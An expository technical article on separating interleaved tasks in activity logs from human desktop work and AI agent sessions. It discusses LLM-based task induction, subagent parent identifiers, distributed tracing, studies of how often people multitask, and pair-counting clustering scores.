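One source of content is the movement of information between documents. TaskTracer, a research system for Windows, records events from office programs, the web browser and the file manager. Users can declare their current task, and TaskTracer then associates every file, message and web page they open with it. *Activity Recognition in Desktop Environments* (Shen, 2009) addresses automatic task recognition and the harder problem of following workflows that unfold over days or weeks alongside many others.

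For these workflows, TaskTracer records actions that transfer information: copying and pasting, saving a file under a new name, copying a file, attaching a file to an email, and saving an attachment. Shen turns them into a graph in which files, messages and web pages are the nodes and the actions are the links. Software then searches the graph for recurring patterns. In one pattern, someone receives a document by email, saves the attachment, edits it, and sends the edited version back. The link between the message and the file remains however long the editing takes.

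This works well on the ten-event log. Events 1, 3, 5 and 10 all act on the report file. Event 7 attaches that file to an email and event 9 sends the email, so all six events are linked. The meeting invitation has no link to any of them. The log records the attachment itself, which is better evidence of a link than similar wording.

Links of this kind can miss connections or create too many. When someone reads a figure on a web page and types it into a report, the link is missed because nothing was copied. Two tasks that use the same spreadsheet are joined through it. Backups would be especially troublesome if the recorder captured their file operations along with the person's, because a backup copies nearly everything and would connect every task on the computer.

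Rebmann and van der Aa first segment the log into tasks, then link those tasks through the objects they share. This can reconnect pieces of work that are far apart, but it can't split a segment that already mixes two tasks.

### Task Model Induction

Task Model Induction, the method Jiang and colleagues tested on shuffled sessions, relies on the general knowledge of a language model, GPT-5.4, at every stage. It needs no plan library, labelled pairs or special recording of data flow.

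In the grounding stage, the model receives each recorded action with the screenshots from before and after it. It describes what the person did, in which document and application, and transcribes the text on the screen. The model is prompted not to invent hidden motives. Each click then has a description in words, which is roughly what a search query has from the start.

The model groups consecutive events into "semantic actions" that each produce one meaningful change, such as revising the wording of a consent form. It works backwards from the end of the log, since only later events show that a change is complete. It then works forwards to group consecutive semantic actions into activities. An activity has one local objective, such as submitting a request for a design change, and ends when the person achieves it, abandons it or moves on.

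**Assigning activities to tasks.** The software goes through the activities in order, starting with an empty list of tasks. Each task has a profile with a summary of at most two sentences and a few identifiers, such as the names of files, projects or people. The model compares each activity with the profiles and adds it to the closest task, or opens a new task if none fits. It then updates that task's profile.

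The identifiers are there because the same task can appear under different names. In one session, the same website appeared as a code repository called study-frontend and as the web address review-trial.web.app. A list containing both names keeps the connection, which a summary alone might lose. The prompt also includes the general rules that "objective continuity beats adjacency" and that neither an interruption nor a change of application implies a new task. A message belongs to the task it is about, so emails don't all end up in a task called "communication".

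A task can still end up on the list twice, for example if its objective drifts or the person returns to it after a long break. So when the log ends, the model reviews all the tasks and merges those with the same objective. It can't split tasks during this review, so any wrong merges remain.

Finally, the software models each task as a separate tree. It builds one tree of goals and subgoals and another that shows the order of the work, including any loops, and then reconciles them. If someone sets up accounts for two users, for instance, the goal tree may treat these as separate subgoals while the other tree shows one repeated procedure, and the combined tree keeps the loop.

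This method still assumes contiguity below the task level. The prompts for forming semantic actions and activities both require consecutive groups without gaps, and only whole activities can move between tasks. Agent logs are an exception because each tool call already counts as an activity.

### The ten-event log again

Task Model Induction normally works from screenshots and a person's mouse and keyboard events, so it would see the backup only if something appeared on the screen. Suppose that the backup displays a short notice each time and that every event becomes its own activity. A successful run would then look like this:

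| Activity | Task | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the sales report | Report (new) | The list of tasks is empty |
| 2. Backup starts | Backup (new) | It has no connection with finishing a report |
| 3. Correct the totals | Report | The file is already in the profile |
| 4. Backup deletes old archive copies | Backup | The notice names the backup program |
| 5. Save the report | Report | Same file |
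| 6. Accept a meeting invitation | Meeting (new) | It has a different objective |
| 7. Attach the report to an email | Report | The attachment is the report |
| 8. Backup finishes | Backup | Same program |
| 9. Send the email | Report | The message is about the report |
| 10. Close the report | Report | Same file |

The result is the correct partition, and a summary could describe it in three lines.

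The run could also go wrong at several points. When forming activities, the model might assign events 3 to 5 a single objective, "correct and save the report". The deletion at event 4 would then remain part of the report task, because no later stage splits an activity. Jiang and colleagues found that errors at this stage, mostly activities that merged two intentions, affected about 6% of the goals in their trees. The deletion could also end up under the report if the archive copies had the report's name, since the identifiers would then point to the wrong task.

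The meeting could be wrongly merged into another task during consolidation. The prompt allows the model to absorb "tiny opportunistic one-off" tasks into a more substantial task nearby, and accepting an invitation fits that description well. This keeps the list of tasks short, but it encourages the kind of wrong merge that regrouping is meant to avoid. The summary might again include the claim that the person sent the report for the meeting.

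### Whether the descriptions improve

Jiang and colleagues compared their task models with two alternatives on 38 recorded sessions of human work. One was a workflow summary made with Wang and colleagues' contiguous method. The other was a complete task model that GPT-5.4 produced in one pass from the list of activities. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each step's description matched what had happened.

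| Method | Accurate steps, GPT-5.5 as judge | Accurate steps, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow summary | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Task model in one pass | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Task Model Induction | 74.9% | 87.8% |

Both language-model judges scored Task Model Induction above the workflow summaries, one by 45 points and the other by 19. The leads differ mostly because the judges gave the summaries such different scores. Two people also rated a sample of the task models from 20 sessions, and the judges' scores fell within the range of theirs on the yes-or-no checks. But the published comparison with human ratings covers only Task Model Induction's output, so it can't show which judge was right about the workflow summaries.

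The results also vary from run to run. When the team repeated the whole process three times, accuracy averaged 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 90.1% with Claude Sonnet 5. The lead holds under either judge despite this variation.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from regrouping. Each session had one assigned task, so there was less to regroup. The team tested versions without the goal tree, the procedure tree or the reconciliation, but no version that differed only in requiring tasks to be contiguous. The workflow summaries are also flat lists of more than 100 steps per session, while the new trees average 19.5 goals. The extra accuracy could come from the trees and loops, from the better grounding of events, or from allowing gaps within tasks.

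Task switching seems to remain a problem even with regrouping. In parts of the tree where switching took up more than a third of the content, GPT-5.5 judged 71.1% of the step descriptions accurate, compared with 79.9% for stretches without detours, repairs or other complications.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the task models were useful to an AI agent. They took 20 families of similar tasks and gave the software one successful demonstration from each. A program then turned each resulting task model into a skill, a written procedure for an agent to consult. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, used the skill to attempt other tasks in the same family. For comparison, the team made skills directly from the demonstrations and from workflow summaries.

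The agent completed 18.57% of the new tasks with skills from Task Model Induction, 14.29% with the better of the two alternatives, 10.00% with skills written by human experts, and 8.57% with no skill. The 30% gain over the better alternative that the paper reports is relative, and the absolute difference is only 4.3 percentage points. The four percentages match 13, 10, 7 and 6 successes out of 70, so the lead may be three tasks.

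The result suggests that the task models preserve something an agent can use. But it is weak evidence for regrouping, because each demonstration showed a single task from start to finish, so the software had few threads, if any, to separate.

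## The case for recording the thread when the action happens

Regrouping log entries by content often reconstructs information the software already had when it wrote the log. When an AI agent starts a subagent, another agent that does part of its work, the program running them has to keep track of which one issued each command to return each result to the right one. A backup program likewise runs as a separate process with its own ID number. The recorder can copy this information into each log entry as a thread identifier.

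The idea suits AI agents particularly well, because all of their tool calls pass through software that developers can change.

### Parent identifiers in agent logs

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the current documentation for developers who build applications on Claude Code, describes how a subagent's messages are linked to the call that started it. The main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. Like any tool call, this one has an identifier, and each message from inside the subagent includes that identifier in a field called `parent_tool_use_id`. The main agent's own messages have no parent call.

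Suppose someone asks an agent to check a sales report and find out why last night's backup failed. The agent starts one subagent for each job, and their messages arrive in a single stream:

| Entry | Parent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The main agent starts a subagent to check the report (call A) |
| 2 | none | The main agent starts a subagent to investigate the backup (call B) |
| 3 | A | Opens the sales report |
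| 4 | B | Opens the backup's error log |
| 5 | A | Notes that the March total is too low |
| 6 | B | Notes that the disk was full |
| 7 | B | Lists the largest files on the disk |
| 8 | A | Corrects the March total |
| 9 | B | Reports why the backup failed |
| 10 | A | Reports the correction |

The software sorts the stream by making an empty list for each parent, then going through the log once and adding each entry to its parent's list. List A gets entries 3, 5, 8 and 10, and list B gets 4, 6, 7 and 9. The software never compares one entry with another, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the log, and the wording of the entries doesn't matter. A summarizer limited to contiguous steps could easily have joined entries 5 and 6 and written "Found that the March total was too low because the disk was full."

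Mixed streams like this are now normal for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), subagents began running in the background by default that week. As with background commands, the Agent call's result then confirms only that the work has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. Up to 20 subagents can run at once unless the developer changes the limit.

Subagents can also start their own subagents, a feature Anthropic added in June 2026. The default limit is three layers below the main agent. With nesting, the parent identifiers form a tree. From any entry, you can find the call that started the agent responsible for it, then the agent that made that call, and so on up to the main agent. A summary can group the entries at any level of the tree.

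In the TypeScript version of the toolkit, each subagent's messages also include an identifier for the subagent itself, which stays the same if the subagent stops and later resumes. The identifier can link the actions in a thread across an interruption of any length, if the subagent works on only one task.

### What the parent agent receives

The main agent receives only the subagent's final message, while the intermediate tool calls and results stay in the subagent's conversation. The main agent may condense that message further when it answers the user.

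Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* gives an example of what this leaves out, using files that Claude Code version 2.1.150 saved to disk. The main session's record shows that a subagent ran for 132 seconds, used 180,020 tokens and made seven tool calls, four of them to read files, but it doesn't show which files. That information is in a separate file, where every line is marked as subagent activity and includes the subagent's identifier.

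A summarizer that reads only the main session therefore gets separate threads, but it has to rely on each subagent's account of its own work. If a subagent's final message leaves out a failed first attempt, the summary will probably leave it out too. To check, the summarizer needs the subagent's file and the identifiers that link it to the main session.

Some of those connections are easily lost. The lines in a subagent's file have a different session identifier from the parent's, which appears only in the folder name. A small companion file does identify the call that started the subagent. But software that gathers these files from many sessions and ignores the folder names cannot match each file to its parent session.

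File edits have a more serious gap. Claude Code saves the snapshots that let a user undo edits in the main session's file, even when a subagent made the edit. Pearce notes that you have to compare timestamps to work out which agent was responsible. If several subagents were editing files at the same time, comparing timestamps involves the same guesswork that identifiers are supposed to remove.

Field names can also be misleading. In GitHub's documentation for its Copilot developer kit, text from a subagent has a `parentToolCallId` that identifies the request behind it. But every event also has a `parentId`, which GitHub says points to the previous event. Following `parentId` to find threads would produce a single chain of the whole session in order, which is no better than having no identifier.

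### Traces and spans

Operators of large websites faced the same problem long before AI agents. A single click can set off work in dozens of programs on different machines, and each program's log mixes entries from many users' requests. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman et al., 2010) describes Google's solution, an early example of distributed tracing.

A trace is all the work that follows from one original request. A span is one part of that work with a start and end time, such as a program's handling of a single call. Each span's record contains the trace's identifier, the span's own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. The first span has no parent.

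For example, suppose that someone emails the sales report from a web page and the request gets the trace identifier T7:

| Trace | Span | Parent span | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | 1 | none | The mail website receives the click on "Send" |
| T7 | 2 | 1 | The attachment service fetches the report |
| T7 | 3 | 2 | The virus scanner checks the report |
| T7 | 4 | 1 | The delivery service sends the email |

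The virus scanner may check hundreds of other files in the same second, but only this check has the identifier T7. The parent spans also record that the check ran because the attachment service requested it.

Programs have to send the identifiers with the request. *Trace Context* (2020), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines a header called `traceparent` to carry them. It contains a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte identifier for the calling span, and flags. A program that receives the header keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own span, and records the caller's span as the parent. If one program fails to pass the header on, the work after it looks like a separate request, which is a form of fragmentation.

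Google avoided much of this risk by putting the tracing code in a few libraries that most of its programs already used, so most developers didn't have to add anything. Agent toolkits are similar because one piece of software handles every tool call. The draft OpenTelemetry conventions for agent logs use the same spans for agents and their tools.

Tracing has trouble when a program combines several requests into one operation. Sigelman and colleagues give the example of writing data from several requests to disk at once. A span belongs to only one trace, so Dapper attributes the whole write to a single request. A partition of a log has the same weakness. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans in other traces, which is more accurate but means that the groups may overlap.

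### What happens when software ignores identifiers

According to release notes from Alibaba's Qwen team, its coding agent, Qwen Code, had a fault in 2026 that interleaved the outputs of parallel subagents in transcripts, and the developers fixed it by isolating each subagent's stream of text.

One plausible cause is that language models produce text in fragments, and a program may add each new fragment to whichever block of text is open. Suppose the two subagents from the earlier example write at the same time. If the fragments are short, the result might be "The March total The disk is too low. was full." A reader would notice this at once. If each fragment is a whole sentence, the result is "The March total is too low. The disk was full." This reads well but suggests a connection that neither subagent made.

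AG-UI, a draft protocol for sending an agent's activity to a user interface, forbids such mixing. Once a message begins under one subagent, no later part may name a different one. Later parts may omit the identifier, but AG-UI's general rule for events is that a missing identifier means the parent agent was responsible. So if a fault removes the identifier from the start of a message, the software may attribute a subagent's words to its parent without any sign of an error.

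Matching tool calls with their results raises the same issue on a smaller scale. When an agent issued several calls in a burst and the number of results equalled the number of calls, Jiang and colleagues matched them in order, the first result with the first call and so on.

This fails if a later call finishes first. Suppose that an agent counts the rows in two files:

| Result, in order of arrival | Call that produced it | Call matched by order |
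|---|---|---|
| 412 rows | Second call: count the rows in the expenses file | First call: count the rows in the sales file |
| 9,860 rows | First call: count the rows in the sales file | Second call: count the rows in the expenses file |

The smaller file took less time, so its result came back first. Matching results to calls by order then gives the sales file 412 rows and the expenses file 9,860. Both numbers are plausible, and nothing in the converted log shows that they are swapped. If each call had its own identifier, repeated on its result, the order of arrival wouldn't matter.

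Jiang and colleagues' rule can also fail when the results arrive in order. If there are fewer results than calls, the rule treats the earliest calls as the ones with no output. This works if the agent first writes a file, which may produce no output, and then reads another. But if it reads first and writes second, the rule matches the text from the file to the write command and leaves the read command with no output.

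If the two calls served the same task, the partition is still correct, but the description of the step may be wrong. If they served different tasks, the error wrongly merges those tasks, and no later stage can undo the merge. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often their rule mismatched results, and the effect on their findings may be negligible.

Order is enough to match tool outputs to calls if the software guarantees it. In *Provide unique identifier for tool calls and responses*, a post on Apple's developer forum, grabbou asked for identifiers because parallel calls to the same tool were hard to match with their outputs. An Apple employee replied that the transcript always lists the outputs in the same order as the calls. Position can then replace an identifier, but only while the list is complete. If a later program removes one output to save space, every output after it matches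 the wrong call.

### Who acted and why

Thread identifiers are much less useful for separating tasks that the same agent performed. Suppose an agent does everything in the ten-event log except the backup. The backup has its own process identifier, so events 2, 4 and 8 form their own group even though they are interleaved with the rest. The other seven events all have the agent's identifier, including event 6, accepting the meeting invitation, which is unrelated to the report.

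The adjusted Rand index (ARI) shows how much this helps. There are 45 pairs of events in the log, and 18 of them belong together. Grouping by identifier joins 24 pairs, including all 18 correct ones. The six false pairs each connect the meeting with an event from the report thread. A random grouping with groups of the same sizes would join 18 × 24 / 45 = 9.6 correct pairs on average. The highest possible score uses the average of 18 and 24, which is 21, so

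ARI = (18 − 9.6) / (21 − 9.6) ≈ 0.74.

The contiguous two-step summary (events 1–5 and 6–10) scores −0.09, slightly worse than chance, so most of the correct grouping comes from the identifiers. But a summarizer could still write "Accepted the meeting and sent the report for it", because both actions have the same identifier.

Identifiers can also split one task into several. In an example from OpenAI, three agents review the same code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. OpenAI's interface labels each output with the name of the agent that produced it, so the developer's program can pick out the main agent's final answer. Someone who treated each agent as a thread would report three tasks instead of one.

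Moving up a level in the tree fixes this example because the three agents share a parent. But the subagents that checked the sales report and investigated the backup also share a parent, and their tasks were separate. The two trees have the same shape, so to choose the right level for each, you have to read the requests and decide whether they had one goal or two.

Agents in different branches of the tree can also influence each other. According to Anthropic's documentation, some Claude Code subagents have a tool for sending messages to other agents in the session. If the backup subagent warns the report subagent that the disk is full, and the report subagent then saves its file elsewhere, the parent identifier still connects that action only with the request to check the report. The tree shows who started each agent but may not show what led to the agent's later actions.

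Software could also record a purpose directly. Documentation on cljdoc, which hosts documentation for Clojure packages, describes an event with an `intent` field that contains a short description of what an agent is doing, such as "Exploring codebase". This is closer to what a summary needs, and the agent writes it while working. But exploring a codebase could be part of almost any programming task, so the field may not distinguish one task from another. The agent also writes the description itself and could be mistaken, whereas an identifier comes from the software that routed the request.

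Another option is to record an identifier for the user's prompt, since unrelated requests often arrive in separate prompts. Pearce found such an identifier on some lines of Claude Code's subagent files. However, one prompt can ask for several things, and one task can take many prompts. If the prompt were "correct the totals, send the report, and accept any invitations", the meeting and the report would again share an identifier.

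### Human work and long-running programs

Recordings of human work usually have no comparable field, because no software assigned the work to a parent request, so the recorder has nothing to copy. TaskTracer's users could declare what they were working on, but they had to do so every time they switched tasks.

The recorder could still note which program received each action, which would sometimes help. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on shuffled sessions, the screen recorder's setup and screenshot operations appeared among people's work, and the software sometimes treated them as separate tasks. A field naming the recorder would have made these operations easy to remove.

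For most office work, though, the program is a poor guide to the task. Suppose a person does the work in the ten-event log, using a spreadsheet program for the report and a mail program for both emails and invitations. Grouping by program puts events 1, 3, 5 and 10 together and the meeting with the two email events, 7 and 9. This splits the report thread and creates the false link between the meeting and the email. The grouping's ARI is 0.51, well below the 0.74 for the version in which an agent did the work.

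Operating system logs have a similar limitation. They usually identify the process behind each file operation, which works well for a program that starts, does one job and exits. Qwen Code now passes session, agent and prompt identifiers to the shell commands it runs. New processes normally inherit such values from the process that started them, so a recorder could trace a file operation back to the agent's request. But a database or mail program that was already running when the agent contacted it would not have inherited these identifiers, and it may also be serving many tasks under a single process number.

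Security investigators face this problem when they trace an attack to its source. Suppose a mail program runs all day, opens 100 messages, and then saves an infected file. The log lists all of this under one process, so any of the 100 messages could be the source. If the program also saves 30 other attachments, each could have come from any message opened before it. Investigators call this dependence explosion, and it amounts to wrongly merging everything the program did into one task.

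Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, divide such a process into smaller units. They start from the observation that long-running programs spend most of their time in loops, and that each pass through the main loop usually handles one input, such as a message or a web request. Their method has four main steps:

1. Run the program on typical work and analyse its machine code to find these loops. This doesn't require the source code.
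2. Find the places in memory through which one pass hands work to another. For example, one loop may put incoming requests in a queue, and a second loop may take them out and process them.
3. Add instructions to the program that log the start and end of each pass, along with any use of those places in memory.
4. Assign each file or network operation to the pass in which it occurred, and connect two passes if one handed work to the other.

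In the mail example, the infected file now belongs to the pass that opened one message, and the other 99 are excluded unless data moved between them. Programs that use queues need the second step, because without it the log would show one unit receiving a request and another acting on it, with no connection between the two.

The added instructions slow the program down only slightly. The bigger drawback is that someone has to analyse and modify each program in advance, and may have to repeat the work for a new version. The test runs also have to exercise the important loops. If the analysis misses a loop, several requests stay merged, and if it misses a data handoff, one request is split into pieces.

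The units also tend to be much smaller than tasks. A web server may handle a whole request in one pass, but an interactive program may run its loop for every click or keystroke, so an afternoon's work on a report could produce thousands of units. These still have to be joined into tasks, and for a person's work the best evidence of which units belong together is usually their content, such as the name of the report.

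## How often work is interleaved

If people and agents rarely alternate between tasks, a summarizer can keep its steps contiguous and only occasionally be wrong. The usually cited figures for how often they alternate range from 17% to 74%, mostly because they measure different things.

A sample session from Jones and Klinkner shows how much the amount of interleaving depends on whether one counts broad tasks or narrow ones. In 17 queries, someone looked for hikes around San Francisco and later for car repairs. The annotators divided the queries into two missions (hiking and the car) and eight narrower goals. Three of the goals were interrupted and later resumed. For example, the person searched for hiking trails in general, looked up a particular park, and then went back to trails in general.

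| What you count | Result |
|---|---|
| Missions with a gap | 0 of 2 |
| Goals with a gap | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Queries that belong to a goal with a gap | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Sessions in which any goal has a gap | 1 of 1 |

All four rows describe the same session. A contiguous summary with one step for the hikes and one for the car would contain no wrong merges. A summary that listed the eight goals separately would need 12 contiguous steps.

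### Tasks in search logs

Across all 312 users, Jones and Klinkner found that 17% of missions (about 310 of 1,820) and 16% of goals (about 470 of 2,922) were "revisited or interleaved". Dividing the searches more finely hardly changed the percentage, but it raised the number of interleaved tasks by half.

The data covered three days for each user, so a "revisited" task may be one the user returned to hours or days later. Some people looked up baby names or checked on a favourite television star every few hours throughout. If they searched for anything else in between, the task has a gap, even if they never switched back and forth within one sitting. A summary of a single afternoon would contain few of the gaps found in a summary of all three days.

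Search tasks are also very short, which leaves little room for an interruption. The median goal had two queries, and 63% of goals lasted less than a minute. Just over a quarter of all queries repeated the one before, for instance because someone had refreshed the page, so some of the two-query goals were really single searches, which can't have a gap. Someone who spends an afternoon on a sales report has many more chances to be interrupted, so 17% is probably too low for longer computer work.

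Lucchese and colleagues looked at shorter periods, splitting activity into sessions at pauses of more than 26 minutes. Of the 307 sessions that annotators sorted by task, 145 (47%) contained more than one task. Those sessions included 1,046 of the 1,424 queries, so the team also reports that about 74% of user activity was multitasking.

The two percentages differ because sessions with several tasks were longer. They averaged 7.2 queries, compared with 2.3 for sessions with one task.

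Neither percentage measures interleaving, since a session can contain several tasks done one after another. Suppose someone sends three queries about train times and then four about a recipe. All seven queries count towards the 74%, but a summary can still describe the session correctly as two contiguous steps. The tasks are interleaved only if the person goes back to train times after starting on the recipe.

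### Counting jumps

Lucchese and colleagues have a measure that does capture this. A jump occurs when one query in a task and the next query in the same task are not next to each other in the log. In their example, a session of nine queries contains three tasks:

- Task 1 has queries 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Task 2 has queries 5 and 7.
- Task 3 has queries 6, 8 and 9.

There are two jumps, from 5 to 7 and from 6 to 8. The team then defines a session's multitasking degree as

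degree = number of tasks with at least one jump / number of tasks.

The degree here is 2/3. If the user finishes each task before starting the next, the degree is 0, however many tasks the session contains.

If steps must be contiguous, the smallest number that avoids mixing tasks is the number of tasks plus the number of jumps, because each task needs one step and each jump adds another. The nine-query session needs 3 + 2 = 5 steps. The ten-event log with the sales report has four jumps in the report thread and two in the backup, so it needs 3 + 6 = 9, the same number as before.

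The multitasking degree is 0.67 for both logs, because two of the three tasks in each log have a jump, but the ten-event log has three times as many jumps. Someone designing a summarizer would learn more from the number of jumps.

The published results give only the degree. Lucchese and colleagues show its distribution in a bar chart without stating the values. The chart's scale stops at 10%, so no single degree above 0 was more common than that. They leave out the bar for 0, explaining that about half of the sessions are already known to contain one task. But that bar would also include sessions in which people did several tasks one after another, which are the sessions that would show how well contiguous steps cope with multitasking. The results therefore establish only that at most 47% of sessions had any interleaving.

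The annotated queries are public, so someone could count the jumps, but the result would still describe unusually active searchers. *Discovering Tasks from Search Engine Query Logs* (Lucchese et al., 2013) reports that the sample came from the 500 users with the most queries, though the same team's earlier paper gives the number as 1,000. Each of the 500 sent at least 729 queries in three months, while more than two-thirds of all users sent fewer than 30. People who search that much may well have longer sessions with more tasks.

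### Switching in recorded computer work

Jiang and colleagues looked for task switching in the 38 recordings of human work that they used to test their software. They found it in 61% of the recordings (about 23) and, coincidentally, counted 61 episodes in total. The recordings last 42.8 hours, so an episode occurred about once every 42 minutes on average.

These episodes had a median length of five semantic actions, such as revising a sentence. Five other kinds of irregular work, including correcting errors and searching for information, had median lengths of 9 to 15 actions.

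Software found the possible episodes, and a person discarded any that the recording didn't support. The count may be too low because this check doesn't add episodes that the software missed.

The 61% is notable because each worker had only one assigned task. Some of the switching was probably personal. Among the mistakes in their tests on shuffled sessions, Jiang and colleagues found 68 cases in which the software had treated part of an assigned task as a separate one. In about a third of these, the person had actually switched to something personal. Switching is likely to be more common in ordinary work, because most jobs involve more than one task and people who know their screen is being recorded probably do fewer personal things than usual.

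These figures suggest that contiguous steps are still fairly workable. If every episode was a single detour, which adds at most two steps, keeping them all separate would add only about three steps to the average session, which lasted a little over an hour. If the software misses a detour, however, a few minutes of personal email may be included in "prepared the presentation".

To build the shuffled tests, Jiang and colleagues cut each session into two to four pieces, each with at least ten activities. An activity consists of one or more semantic actions, so a typical real episode, with five semantic actions, would have been too short to include. The tests therefore provide more evidence about long alternations between tasks than about the brief detours that were common in the original recordings.

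### Field studies of office work

In *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, González and Mark (2004) followed 14 employees of an investment management company (six business analysts, four software developers and four managers) to find out how often people switch over a whole working day. A researcher sat behind each employee for three days and recorded, to the second, when the employee opened a program, made a call, picked up a document or spoke to someone.

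The employees spent an average of just over three minutes on one of these events before moving to another, excluding formal meetings and personal time. Many of these changes were within the same piece of work, so the average does not mean that employees changed task every three minutes. Someone who reads an email about a report, opens the report and then phones a colleague about it has gone through three events without changing task.

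González and Mark therefore grouped related events into working spheres, which are larger pieces of work such as projects. People worked in about ten spheres a day and stayed in each for an average of 11.5 minutes at a time. That average time is the more useful figure for judging whether steps should be contiguous.

Their averages allow a rough estimate of how many separate stretches a day's work falls into. People spent 33.5 minutes a day on each sphere, in stretches of 11.5 minutes, so each sphere was split into about 2.9 stretches, and ten spheres made about 29. A contiguous summary of the day would therefore need about 29 steps to cover ten spheres, and 19 of those steps would be returns to a sphere the person had already started.

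A computer log would contain fewer returns than this. The employees used their computers for only 37% of the day, and many switches happened on the phone or in conversation. If someone stops editing a report to discuss another project with a colleague and then goes back to editing, the log shows only a pause, and the report's actions are still next to each other. But even if only half of the returns appeared in the log, the summary would need nearly twice as many steps as there were pieces of work.

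Counting interruptions, rather than returns to the interrupted task, would overstate how often work is interleaved. González and Mark cite O'Conaill and Frohlich's finding that people did not resume their original task after 41% of interruptions. If they never resume it, the first task ends where the second begins, and a contiguous summary can describe both correctly.

The company was also unusually hectic. Telephones rang constantly, people called to each other over the cubicle walls, and one analyst said that every trade was worth at least a million dollars. However, a follow-up study suggests that the switching was not peculiar to this office. In *Managing Currents of Work*, González and Mark (2005) observed 36 people at two companies and found that they continually switched between groups of collaborators during the day.

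Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2004 diary study by Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite as evidence that office workers interleave their goals. Diaries can cover more time than in-person observation, but González and Mark chose not to use them because they expected diaries to disrupt the work and give inaccurate results.

These field studies are more than 20 years old. Chat programs and video calls have moved many conversations onto the computer, so a log made today would probably capture more of the kind of switches that the 2004 employees made by phone or over a cubicle wall. The recordings that Jiang and colleagues studied don't show whether people also switch more often than they used to, because the workers had only one task to do.

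### AI agents that work in parallel

AI agents often do several things at once, but this doesn't necessarily produce an interleaved log. Suppose you want an agent to correct a sales report and investigate a failed backup. You could start a separate session for each job. The sessions would run at the same time, but each would have its own log with a single thread, so the assumption that a task's steps are contiguous would hold for both.

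You could also give both jobs to one session. The agent might start a subagent to investigate the backup, then correct the report while it waits. The main log would then contain the start of the backup investigation, the work on the report, and the subagent's findings about the backup. The work is the same as before, but the backup thread now jumps over the work on the report.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several ways of running work in parallel, which differ in where the results go:

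| What runs alongside other work | Where its results or messages go |
|---|---|
| Subagent | Back to the conversation that started it |
| Separate background session | Only to the user |
| Agent team, an experimental feature that is off by default | Directly between the agents in the team |
| Background shell command | Back to the conversation that started it |

Subagents and background commands can therefore interleave work in the main log, while a background session normally doesn't affect other logs. But Claude can also send messages between a user's sessions, so a session working on the report might get a message about the backup in the middle of its log.

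Combining logs can also create interleaving. If a company collects the logs of two background sessions, one working on a report and the other on a backup, and sorts all the entries by time, actions from the two tasks will alternate even though each session did only one task. The simplest solution is to summarize each log before combining them.

Many agents can also be working on a single task. Claude Code has a command that splits one large change to a program into 5 to 30 parts and gives each part to a subagent. The log may be very busy, but every subagent is working towards the same change. Similarly, an agent that runs a program's tests in the background while it continues to edit the program is probably still doing one task.

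Some background work begins without anyone choosing to multitask. According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), a change in early November moves a background subagent's shell command to the background after three minutes, so that the prompt cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the earlier conversation, doesn't expire while the command runs. Another change that week moves an agent's running command to the background when a message arrives, so that the agent receives it sooner. If the message asks for something unrelated, the agent can begin the new task before the old command finishes, and the command's result will arrive in the middle of the new work.

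Outside tools can have the same effect. Claude Code connects to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use other programs. Since November, Claude Code has immediately moved a request to the background when one of these programs runs it as a long task. Claude gets the result when it is ready.

These changes create more opportunities for interleaving, but Anthropic's documentation and release notes don't give figures for how often it happens. Neither do Jiang and colleagues, who had logs from 195 agent runs but counted task switching only in the recordings of people. Each agent run had one assigned task, so even a count of switches in those logs would be weak evidence of how often agents interleave work when they receive a stream of unrelated requests.

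A useful estimate of interleaving would need logs from agents in everyday use, with each action labelled by task so that switches between tasks can be counted. Counting subagents and background commands would be easier, but it would overstate interleaving wherever they all served the same task. It would also miss the simplest kind, in which a user interrupts one request with another and the agent later returns to the first.

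## Which cues separate threads, and where they fail

Once the actions in a log have correct task labels, you can also measure how well software separates the threads. The usual method is to count pairs of actions, checking for each pair whether the two have the same thread label and whether the software put them in the same step.

### Scoring a grouping by its pairs

Of the 45 pairs of events in the ten-event log, 18 belong together, 15 in the report thread and three in the backup thread. The two-step summary (events 1–5 and 6–10) joins ten pairs in each step, or 20 in all. Seven of these are correct: three pairs of report events in each step, plus the backup pair of events 2 and 4.

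| | Same step | Different steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same thread | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Different threads | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Precision, the share of joined pairs that belong together, is 7 out of 20, or 35%. Recall, the share of pairs belonging together that the summary joins, is 7 out of 18, or 39%. Wrong merges lower precision by creating the 13 false pairs, and fragmentation lowers recall by causing the 11 missed pairs.

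The ARI combines both errors in one score and corrects it for luck. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, writes A for the pairs that one grouping joins (here the true threads, 18), B for the pairs that the other joins (the summary, 20), T for the pairs that both join (7), and M for all pairs (45). You can then derive the score as follows:

1. Count the agreements. Both groupings join T pairs and both separate M − A − B + T pairs, so they agree on M − A − B + 2T = 45 − 18 − 20 + 14 = 21.
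2. Work out how many agreements luck would give. If you keep the sizes of the steps but deal the events into them at random, each pair has a B/M chance of landing in one step. On average, AB/M = 18 × 20 / 45 = 8 of the true pairs do. Putting 8 in place of T gives 45 − 18 − 20 + 16 = 23 agreements.
3. Divide the gain over luck by the largest possible gain. Perfect agreement would cover all 45 pairs, so the score is (21 − 23) / (45 − 23) = −2/22 ≈ −0.09.

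In symbols, the gain over luck is 2(T − AB/M) and the largest possible gain is A + B − 2AB/M. Halving both gives the usual formula:

ARI = (T − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M) = (7 − 8) / (19 − 8) ≈ −0.09.

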